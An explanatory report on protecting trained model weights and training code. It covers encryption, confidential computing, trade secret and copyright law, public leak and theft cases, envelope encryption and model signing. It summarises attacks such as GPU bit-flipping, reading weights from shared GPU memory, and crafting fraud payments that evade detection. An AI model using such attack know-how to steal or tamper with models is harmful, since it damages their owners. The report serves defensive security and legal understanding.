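# Protecting trained models and training code as intellectual property: confidential computing, encryption and obfuscation

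## What is being protected, and from whom?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training by working through examples. Training can draw on years of collected data and, for the largest models, tens or hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. The result is an ordinary file that anyone with access can copy in minutes. Owners therefore treat the weights and the surrounding code as intellectual property, and they have three main technical ways to protect them. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Confidential computing uses special processor hardware to keep a running program out of reach of whoever operates the machine. Obfuscation rewrites a model or program so that it still works but is hard to understand or reuse.

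How much any of these techniques helps depends on what the owner wants to keep and who is trying to take it. A bank that screens card payments for fraud is a good example because it owns all the assets in question and faces nearly every kind of attacker.

### The bank's three assets

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system usually works. The bank takes the raw facts of a payment, such as the amount and the merchant's country, and adds figures computed from past payments on that card and at that payment terminal. Hand-written rules and a trained model then check this data, and the payment goes through only if both accept it.

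Feature-engineering code computes those added figures. *Towards automated feature engineering for credit card fraud detection using multi-perspective HMMs* (2019) lists simple examples, such as the number of payments a cardholder made in the past 24 hours and the amount spent in that time. Another feature might divide the number of payments in the last hour by the average hourly number for the month. A customer who makes 72 payments in a 30-day month averages 0.1 an hour, so four payments in one hour give a ratio of 40, which is much more informative than the count alone. Good features can be valuable. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) cites an earlier team that claimed a 54% drop in false alarms after it automated its feature engineering. The same code would also show a fraudster what the bank watches, so someone who learned that the window is one hour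 could wait 61 minutes before the next payment.

Training code includes the scripts and settings used to train the model and the rules for choosing and preparing its data. Revolut, a British digital bank, has published an unusual amount of detail about its own. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding parts of customers' histories (15% of individual entries, plus some whole events and some whole types of field) and training the model to fill the gaps. It also describes a way of packing records together that makes training two to five times faster. A competitor that stole code like this from a more secretive bank would avoid many trial runs, though it would still need data to train on.

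The weights are the numbers that training produces. In a neural network, they are the multipliers that the network applies to its inputs, layer after layer. A fraud model may instead use decision trees. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) proposes them for scoring card payments, at 0.6 milliseconds per payment. The learned numbers in a decision tree are the thresholds at which it branches and the scores at the ends of the branches.

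Revolut trained its largest model on 24 billion events from the records of 26 million users. Training took about two weeks on 32 Nvidia H100 processors, or roughly 10,750 processor-hours. A rival could rent that much computing but not the users' records, so most of the model file's value probably comes from the data. Compared with Revolut's existing fraud model, the new one raised the share of frauds caught by 64.7% in relative terms, and the share of alarms that were genuine by 16.7%. The team withheld the absolute figures as commercially sensitive.

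A competitor can use stolen weights to run the model, and a fraud ring can use them to test attacks. In *Foe for Fraud* (2025), an attacker with full access to a simple fraud model calculates the smallest change to a payment that should get a detected fraud accepted. Both uses also require knowing the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers and connections) and being able to compute the same features in the same order. Without the feature-engineering code, the thief has a model whose inputs are several hundred unlabelled columns.

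Stolen code can also help a thief approximate the weights, provided that he finds data close enough to the bank's. *FRAUDability* (2023) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. The attacker has only X and f, so he collects substitute data and trains a stand-in model on it to estimate w.

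Which asset matters most depends on the owner. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they are the product of everything that went into training. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The ranking is less clear for the bank. Fraud patterns shift and the bank keeps retraining, so stolen weights become outdated. Lunghi and colleagues assume that fraudsters may know how the features work but do not know the current weights. Revolut's approach reduces the need for hand-made features, which may in time make the feature code less valuable, but code is still needed to sort amounts into bands and compress time gaps before they reach the model.

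### How large the files are

Each weight is also called a parameter, and the size of a weight file follows from a short multiplication:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Model parameters are commonly stored in two bytes (16 bits) each. At that size, Revolut's models, with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters, would take up 20 megabytes, 200 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. The published files of a family of open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence are close to two bytes per parameter. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the smallest model has 1.078 billion parameters and takes up 2.2 gigabytes, and the largest has 379.167 billion and takes up 758 gigabytes.

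Storing each number less precisely shrinks the file. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page lists four-bit weights, which at half a byte each would fill 1.4 terabytes. The programmer Simon Willison put the actual download at 1.56 terabytes (Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Some of the difference comes from the scaling factors that four-bit formats also have to store.

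RAND argues that the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 758-gigabyte file would take about an hour and forty minutes to copy. The bank's 2-gigabyte model lacks this protection because copying it would take only 16 seconds. Code is smaller still. Ten thousand lines at forty characters a line come to 400 kilobytes, which fits in an email. An algorithmic insight, a technique that improves a model, may need no file at all, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some can be conveyed in a brief conversation. Revolut's method for compressing time gaps, for example, is one formula, 8 · ln(1 + t/8), where t is the number of seconds since the latest event.

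### Theft and tampering

Theft is a loss of confidentiality, the security engineer's term for secrecy. Suppose an analyst at the bank copies the fraud model to a memory stick and sells the copy. The bank's own copy works exactly as before, so the bank may never find out.

Tampering is a loss of integrity, in which someone changes the weights or the code and the owner keeps trusting the output. *GPUHammer* (2025) describes an attack that accesses rows of memory on a graphics processor so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. In image-recognition models with 16-bit weights, flipping one bit in one weight was enough to cut accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. Some of the 16 bits hold an exponent, which sets the scale of the number, and changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655, far larger than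 the weights around it. Flipping the bits that hold the fine digits did almost no damage.

Error-correcting memory was sufficient against the first attacks of this kind. *GPUThor* (2026) has since introduced uneven access patterns designed to defeat it.

A fraudster would want a less noticeable change than that, perhaps one that lowers the risk score for a single merchant and leaves overall accuracy unchanged. He may also leave the model alone and design his payments so that it misclassifies them. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) calls this evasion and also classifies it as an attack on integrity. Encrypting or signing the weight file doesn't directly prevent evasion, since the file never changes, but keeping the weights secret makes such payments harder to design.

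### Data at rest, in transit and in use

The fraud model passes through three states: at rest on a disk, in transit over the network to the server that will run it, and in use while that server computes with it. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022), an industry group, observes that organisations now commonly encrypt data at rest and in transit but leave it exposed in use.

The server has to decrypt the model's weights before it can use them. To score a payment, it must multiply a feature, say the ratio of 40, by a weight, say 0.5, and get 20. Encryption turns the stored 0.5 into a pattern of bits with no usable relation to 0.5, and multiplying that pattern by 40 gives nonsense. The server therefore decrypts the weights into its working memory. Anyone who controls the operating system, or the software that divides one physical machine among several customers, can read that memory and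 usually alter it.

Criminals have exploited this gap for years. The consortium cites the breach of the American retailer Target, in which malicious software scraped card data from memory. A model is easier to steal than a card number in one respect, because it stays in memory for as long as the service runs, while a card number is there only for an instant. Two techniques address the problem. A trusted execution environment isolates part of the processor so that the machine's operator cannot read what is inside, and homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers without decrypting them.

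### Four cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble data, and is fast enough for files of any size. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so once the 2-gigabyte fraud model is encrypted, its owner has to guard only the key.

Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. The owner publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. Because the method is slow, systems mostly use it to send or agree on a symmetric key, which they then use to encrypt the data.

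A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, often 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches. But computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder who can replace both the model and the fingerprint stored beside it will go unnoticed.

A digital signature solves that problem. The owner computes the hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the file is unchanged and came from the key's holder. According to the *digital signature* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, a signature does not provide confidentiality, so a signed model is as easy to steal as an unsigned one.

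### The attackers, by access

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, which is useful for deciding how much protection to buy. Sorting them by the access they start with better shows which techniques help against which attackers.

An outside hacker starts with no access and has to break in. An insider is an employee or contractor whose job already provides some access. The operator of a rented server is the cloud company, or anyone on its staff with administrator rights or a key to the building. The model may also be on a device that someone else owns, such as a shopkeeper's payment terminal or a customer's phone, if a bank puts a small fraud model there. A paying customer, such as a smaller bank that buys fraud scores, sends questions and sees only the answers. A state intelligence service can take any of these positions by hacking, recruiting an employee or pressuring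 a supplier.

The table assumes that the bank encrypts its stored files and its network connections and does nothing special about memory.

| Attacker | At rest | In transit | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Scrambled copy, unless they also get the key | Scrambled copy | Yes, after breaking into the server |
| Insider | Yes, if the job comes with the key | Yes, with control of either end | Yes, with administrator rights |
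| Operator of a rented server | Scrambled copy, if the bank keeps the key elsewhere | Scrambled copy | Yes |
| Owner of a device that holds the model | Yes, with effort, as the device also holds the key | Yes, with effort | Yes, with effort |
| Paying customer | No | Own questions and answers only | No |
| State intelligence service | Yes, by any route above | Scrambled copies in bulk, or more by the routes above | Yes, by any route above |

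The protection in the server operator's row is weaker than it looks. The server needs the decryption key to run the model, and on an ordinary machine the operator can read the memory that key passes through. Anyone who can read the data in use can therefore usually decrypt the stored copy as well.

A paying customer cannot reach the model in any of the three states but can still learn from it. A fraudster testing stolen cards is in a similar position but gets even less information, since he sees only whether each payment passes. Lunghi and colleagues built a program that works under roughly those conditions. It chooses the details a fraudster controls, such as the amount, submits the payment, notes whether the bank blocks it and adjusts its next attempt. On three datasets and against two detection systems, it learned to get fraudulent payments accepted without access to the weights.

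## What has been stolen so far, and what does the law protect?

Few thefts or leaks of AI models and code are publicly known, and most of the people responsible already had permission to see what they took. The table groups the best-known cases by how the model or code got out.

| Route | Case | What got out | Weights? | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Google engineer Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | 1,255 documents, mostly on AI chips and data centres | No | Guilty of trade secret theft; both sides appealing |
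| Insider | xAI engineer Xuechen Li, 2025 | Allegedly xAI's entire code base | None reported | Restraining order against Li; xAI lost a related suit against OpenAI and is appealing |
| Insider | OpenAI engineer, 2026 | Possibly talk in an executive meeting room | No sign of it | Plea of not guilty |
| Authorised recipient | Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Four models, 7 to 65 billion parameters | Yes | Copies still circulate |
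| Authorised recipient | Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 | One model, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Copies still circulate |
| Packaging mistake | Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code | No | Copies and rewrites still circulate |
| Outside intrusion | OpenAI's staff forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | No | No public charges |
| Outside intrusion | Anthropic's business systems, 2026 | Some customer contact and account details | No | The two sides dispute how serious it was |

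### Insiders

Ding worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, so his job gave him access to the documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied their contents into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account. Google logged transfers out of its network, but this method helped him avoid immediate detection. He started in May 2022. Google noticed a later batch of uploads in December 2023, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google then learned that he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing, and at the end of that month it found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one.

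Ding, a former Google engineer, took about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors presented 105 of the documents as trade secrets. These covered chip designs, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of processors work together, so Ding took the means of training large models but not a trained model.

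In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence of that intent but upheld the theft counts (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced to a year less a day and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the decision on the espionage counts, and the US has imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies linked to Ding (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*,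 2026). Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The case against Xuechen Li, one of the first 20 or so engineers at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is still mostly allegation. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his logs, and that he later admitted the theft in a handwritten document. A court barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its files, and OpenAI withdrew the offer.

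xAI then sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had encouraged staff to bring secrets with them. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend it. Asking a recruit about past work, she held, does not amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her reasons). xAI filed an appeal in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

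Such suits are becoming more common. Apple sued OpenAI over trade secrets that same month, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*. In October, OpenAI alleged that one of its former employees had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI was for alleged eavesdropping rather than copying files. Staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and prosecutors charged an engineer with intercepting, or trying to intercept, conversations. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's announcement, adds that the device's contents were encrypted. OpenAI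 saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). If the charge is proven, the likely target was what executives knew and planned, which file encryption would not have protected.

### Recipients, mistakes and intruders

Both leaks of weights began when the owner sent the file to someone else. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but everyone who had already downloaded one kept a working model. That July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

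In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Within days Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early-access customer. He said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner trace a leak. Mistral let the file stay up, and Mensch left a comment suggesting that the uploader consider giving credit. The leaked copy stored its weights at reduced precision but was still usable.

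In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Companies usually ship this kind of program in a compressed form that is hard for people to read. Anthropic's public release also included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed program back to the original code, so anyone who downloaded the package could reconstruct the source. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said that no customer data or credentials had leaked. The package did not contain the model's weights.

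Outsiders have broken in too. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered an internal OpenAI forum in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. *eSecurity Planet* reported that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said the intrusion had exposed no weights, source code or conversations with its models. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-reporting programme. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

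### What so small a sample can show

These cases show that each route has worked at least once. They also suggest that encrypting stored files would have made little difference, because Ding, Li and the two recipients had legitimate access, and Anthropic published the code itself. None of the public accounts describes anyone breaking a cipher or reading a model out of a server's memory.

The sample cannot show how common each route is, because some thefts are much easier to notice than others. Suppose companies catch half of ten thefts by insiders and 2% of fifty thefts by foreign intelligence services. The public record would then contain five thefts by insiders and one by an intelligence service, although intelligence services had committed five times as many. These numbers are invented, but the bias probably runs in this direction. Insiders leave logs under their own names, and employers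 check those logs when people resign. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because somebody posted the files. A competitor or government that copied weights for its own use would have good reason to keep quiet, and the owner might not notice because its own copy would still work.

Owners may also keep a theft quiet because disclosing it can alarm customers and investors. Prosecutors bring only the cases they can prove, so some thefts may never reach court. The lack of any confirmed theft of weights from inside a leading laboratory is therefore weak evidence that none has happened.

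### What counts as a trade secret

Trade secret law is the main legal protection for weights and unpublished code. In US federal law, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes theft of trade secrets a crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue. Under both statutes, information qualifies if it has economic value because other people do not know it, if they cannot readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

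The owner also has to prove that the defendant misappropriated the secret. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence, or disclosing or using it while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was acquired that way. A court can then order the defendant to stop and to pay damages. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount to the original award.

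The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, sets very similar conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such material do not generally know it or have ready access to it. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. Member states apply the directive through their own laws and courts.

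Model weights fit these definitions well. The American law firm Beck Reed Riden argues in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that weights and proprietary training methods "comfortably satisfy" the US test. The firm finds it harder to say whether a model's answers, which any customer can collect, qualify. A bank's feature-engineering code is a mixed case. Researchers have published features such as the number of payments in the past 24 hours, so a bank can hardly call that one secret. An unusual combination of features with carefully tuned time windows could qualify.

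American criminal law has not always protected code that a company keeps for its own use. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded parts of the bank's high-speed trading code to a server in Germany in 2009 before leaving for a competitor. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because the statute covered only secrets in products made for sale, and the bank did not intend to sell its trading system. Congress extended the law to services and internal products later that year. Without that change, the law might not have covered a fraud model that a bank uses only internally.

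### Why copying by fair means is legal

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The EU directive likewise permits independent discovery, and lets people observe, study, take apart and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid contract forbids it.

A patent gives its owner a monopoly, but only for a limited time and in exchange for publishing the invention. Trade secret law doesn't stop competitors from working out the invention for themselves. If it did, an owner could have an indefinite monopoly without publishing anything. The US Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), when it allowed state trade secret laws to exist alongside patents.

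So a rival of the bank may arrive at the same ratio of recent to average payments and use it freely. Someone who buys a second-hand payment terminal may be entitled to examine the model inside it. The burden of proof in court can also fall on the owner of the secret. In July 2026 an appeals court overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove the secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

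Publication usually ends trade secret protection. Under US law, a person who knows that he has received a trade secret by mistake may not use it, provided that he finds out before he has materially changed his position in reliance on it. That rule might help an owner who emails a model to the wrong address, but it is much less useful once thousands of strangers have the file, because the information is no longer secret.

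### Proving that a rival used it

An owner who can show that a file was copied may still lose a case against the company that hired the person who copied it. California courts do not treat mere possession of a secret as misappropriation. They also reject the theory, accepted in some other states, that an employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what he knows. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that the order that kept Li out of OpenAI also made it harder for xAI to argue that OpenAI had used anything he took.

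The use of stolen training methods is difficult to detect from outside a company. A company can learn that its customer list was stolen when its customers get calls, but a stolen training recipe may show up only as a somewhat better model, and every company in the industry keeps releasing better models. Beck Reed Riden looks for guidance in an earlier dispute over self-driving cars. WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking source code to a new company, which demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently in that time, and that the rival had mounted its radar in the same unusual place on the roof, which the stolen code would require. The court granted a preliminary injunction in 2019.

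A similar argument might work for a training method that saves a rival a year of experiments. The argument would be harder to make for a small improvement, and even developers of large models struggle to tell which part of training produced which ability.

### Do encryption and access controls prove "reasonable measures"?

Courts consider whether the owner's precautions, taken together, were reasonable given the value of the secret and the cost of protecting it. Security vendors sometimes present encryption as a way to meet this test, but it is only one of the precautions courts consider.

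Courts do not require perfect precautions. In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to record a secret process, and the court refused to require the company to put a roof over the construction site. *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991) involved engineering drawings that the owner kept in a vault but also lent to suppliers, many of whom kept their copies. Judge Richard Posner sent the case to trial, reasoning that security costs money and that a judge should rule precautions inadequate without a trial only in an extreme case. He also treated the precautions as evidence, because an owner who spends money guarding something probably considers it valuable, and a competitor is less likely to have obtained a well-guarded secret innocently.

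Encryption counts as evidence of efforts to protect a secret, but *Yellowfin Yachts v. Barker Boatworks* (2018) shows why it may not be enough. A boat builder limited access to its customer records and protected them with passwords. But it also encouraged a sales executive to keep the information on his own phone and laptop, never got him to sign the confidentiality agreement and gave him no instructions for securing the data. The appeals court held that no reasonable jury could find these efforts sufficient. In 2020, the Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart in Germany similarly criticised allowing staff to store secret files on private devices without password protection.

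The Ding trial tested a much larger set of precautions. Google used guards, cameras and badge readers, authenticated every device on its network, logged file transfers, and limited some material to staff who needed it. Employees signed confidentiality agreements and took security training. The defence replied that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company's confidentiality labels were incoherent, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The jury convicted on every count after three hours, and the judge left the theft verdicts in place. Wide internal access therefore does not defeat trade secret protection, at least when a company has many other controls. Because juries do not give reasons, the verdict does not show which of Google's measures were necessary.

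xAI's complaint lists full disk encryption among its measures, alongside background checks, training and signed agreements. Disk encryption protects a laptop that a stranger steals from a car. It does nothing against an employee who has logged in, because the computer decrypts each file he opens. That makes it reasonable evidence of a careful owner and almost irrelevant to the theft that xAI alleges. No court has ruled on xAI's measures in the case against OpenAI, which failed on other grounds.

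The bank should therefore be able to show who could decrypt the model, why they needed to, and what happened to their access when they left. An encrypted file would be weak evidence that the bank had protected the model if the key was in a folder open to the whole company. A small firm that keeps an unencrypted model on a well-guarded server with three authorised users might still meet the legal standard.

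Access controls also matter under hacking law. The US Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person does not violate the federal computer fraud statute merely by misusing information he is entitled to access. A bank analyst who copies a fraud-detection model from a folder open to him may therefore have stolen a trade secret without violating that statute. If the bank had blocked his access to the folder and he got in anyway, it could use both laws against him.

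### Does copyright cover the weights?

If copyright covers model weights, it protects them even after publication, and against people who never signed a contract. Meta relied on copyright in 2023 when it sent takedown notices over LLaMA. One notice led GitHub to remove a download script by the developer Shawn Presser, who filed a counter-notice arguing that nobody can hold a copyright in model weights. The dispute never produced a ruling, and no American court has settled the question since.

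The argument for protecting model weights by copyright starts with the US Copyright Act, which defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to bring about a certain result. Weights determine a model's result, and people choose the training data, the architecture and the objective. Photographers also use a machine to record an image, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photographer can be an author.

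But a photographer can see and control roughly what the picture will show, while an engineer cannot predict any particular weight among a billion, and a second training run from a different random starting point produces a different set. Comparing weights with compiled software also does little to support copyright, because a compiler translates instructions that a person wrote, while a training script contains no earlier version of the weights to translate. The cost of training does not establish copyright either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that effort without originality is not enough. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that the Copyright Act requires a human author.

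The case against protection looks stronger, particularly for the thresholds in a bank's decision trees, which an algorithm picks by measuring which split best separates fraud from ordinary payments. It looks similar under European law, which protects an author's own intellectual creation and requires free and creative choices. The EU has a separate right for databases that took substantial investment, but its top court held in 2004 that the right covers investment in collecting existing data, not in creating new data. The entries in a database must also be independent of each other, and a single weight has little meaning on its own.

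A weight file may contain other people's copyrighted work even if the file's owner has no copyright in the file itself. In November 2025, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that the lyrics stored in them counted as copies. The same month, the English High Court held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store the training images.

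The uncertainty about copyright also affects encryption. US law prohibits breaking a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. If weights have no copyright, an owner who encrypts only the weights may be unable to use that law against someone who breaks the encryption. Encrypting the weights together with human-written code could help, because the lock would then protect something that copyright clearly covers.

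### Source code

Copyright protects human-written source code as soon as it is written, in both the US and the EU, and the protection remains after a leak. Anthropic could therefore send takedown notices for copies of Claude Code's source even though anyone could read it. The notices initially led to the removal of thousands of repositories, including some unrelated to the leak, and Anthropic withdrew most of the notices.

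Copyright protects the text of the code but not the idea behind it. A competitor who copies the bank's feature code line by line infringes, but one who reads a description of the ratio and writes a new program to compute it does not. Translating leaked code into another programming language is riskier, because a translation can infringe. Within days of the Claude Code leak, developers used AI tools to produce versions in other languages, which made the copyright less useful in practice even where the legal claim was good.

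Using AI to write code also weakens a company's copyright claim to it. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally do not give a user enough control to be the author of what a model generates. A company whose engineers mostly direct AI systems may therefore have no copyright in large parts of its code, although human selection, arrangement and editing can still qualify. Trade secret protection does not depend on who wrote the code, so it may matter more to such a company than it did when people wrote all the code themselves.

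### What patents and licences add

A patent can protect a training technique for up to 20 years from filing, even against a rival who discovers it independently. Google, for instance, holds patents on dropout, a method of switching off random parts of a network during training, and on the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Patents are published, so they are a poor fit for anything the owner hopes to hide. They also do little to protect weights, because even if an office granted a patent on one particular list of numbers, a rival could easily avoid it by training the model a little longer.

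Ordinary applications of machine learning may not qualify for a patent. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the US appeals court for patent cases rejected claims to using machine learning to schedule television broadcasts and live events. It held that applying established methods to a new kind of data is an abstract idea, which cannot be patented. A bank that trained standard decision trees on card payments would face the same objection, though a new way of training them might qualify.

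Licences can go further than any of these rights, because the parties set the terms. A bank that supplies its fraud model to a smaller bank can forbid copying, reverse engineering and training a competing model on the model's scores, and can require deletion when the contract ends. In the EU, a contractual ban on reverse engineering can remove the freedom the directive otherwise gives to study a product, though separate software rules protect some kinds of testing and decompiling whatever the contract says.

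But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta's licence applied to the researchers who had requested LLaMA, not to strangers who downloaded the leaked copy. To stop them, Meta would have needed a copyright in the weights, or a trade secret that had somehow survived being posted on a public message board.

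## What can encryption and signatures do for a stored model?

Encryption can make a stolen model file useless to the thief, and a signature can reveal that someone has changed the file. Both protect the file in storage but do little to protect the weights once a server has loaded them into memory.

### Envelope encryption

Organisations usually encrypt large files with two keys, in a scheme called envelope encryption. For the bank's 2-gigabyte fraud model, it works as follows:

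1. The bank's software generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weight file with it, typically using AES, the standard symmetric cipher.
2. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a master key without ever releasing it, encrypts the data key. Engineers call this wrapping.
3. The software stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted weights and erases the unwrapped one.
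4. When the scoring server starts, it asks a key management service to unwrap the data key. The service checks its access rules and logs the request. If the rules allow it, the module unwraps the key and the service returns it over an encrypted connection.
5. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

The bank could not send the whole model through the module. Amazon's key service, for example, directly encrypts at most 4 kilobytes at a time. Using two keys also makes the master key easier to replace, because the bank only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data key, not the 2-gigabyte model. If the bank destroys the master key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including backups it has lost track of, unless someone has already obtained the data key.

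AES-GCM, a common way of using the AES cipher, can safely encrypt only about 64 gigabytes in one operation, so a 758-gigabyte language model must be split into at least 12 pieces. The software must also record the order of the pieces, or an attacker could swap them. For each piece, AES-GCM produces a short tag that reveals any change made by someone without the key.

The access rules largely determine how much protection the bank gets. The bank might let the scoring service, but not the analysts, unwrap the key, and require two people to approve any change to the rules. Without the second approval, an administrator who can edit the rules can give himself access.

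This arrangement works well against stolen disks, lost backups and careless copies. If an analyst drags the encrypted 2-gigabyte file into a personal cloud folder, nobody can read it without the key. Encryption doesn't always protect a model in an exposed storage bucket (a folder in a cloud storage service). Cloud providers often encrypt buckets by default with keys they manage themselves, and they decrypt the files automatically for anyone the bucket's settings let in. If the bank makes such a bucket public by mistake, strangers can download readable weights. A master key with its own access rules prevents this, because a stranger who reaches the file still has no permission to unwrap the data key.

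Envelope encryption does not protect the model from an attacker who can read the server's memory after step 5. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated such an attack on a graphics processor (GPU) shared by several programs. The attacking program started with ordinary user rights, gained access to all of the GPU's memory, and read the weights of a language model that another program was running. The bank can make step 4 stricter by having the key service require an attestation report, a signed statement of what software the server is running, before it unwraps any key.

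### Hashing and signing a model

The AES-GCM tag cannot protect the bank from anyone who holds the data key, since that person can alter the model and encrypt it again with a valid tag. The tag also doesn't help when the bank downloads an open model from another company. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. A digital signature lets the second team check what it has received.

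A model is usually a folder of weight files, settings and, for a language model, the table used to split text into tokens. OpenSSF's signing software computes a hash of every file, lists the names and hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file. The recipient's software recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed manifest.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of Model Signing in April 2025. This version handles models of any format and size, and the signature has the same layout whichever kind of key the owner uses. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop Model Signing, reports that NVIDIA has adopted the specification for its model catalogue.

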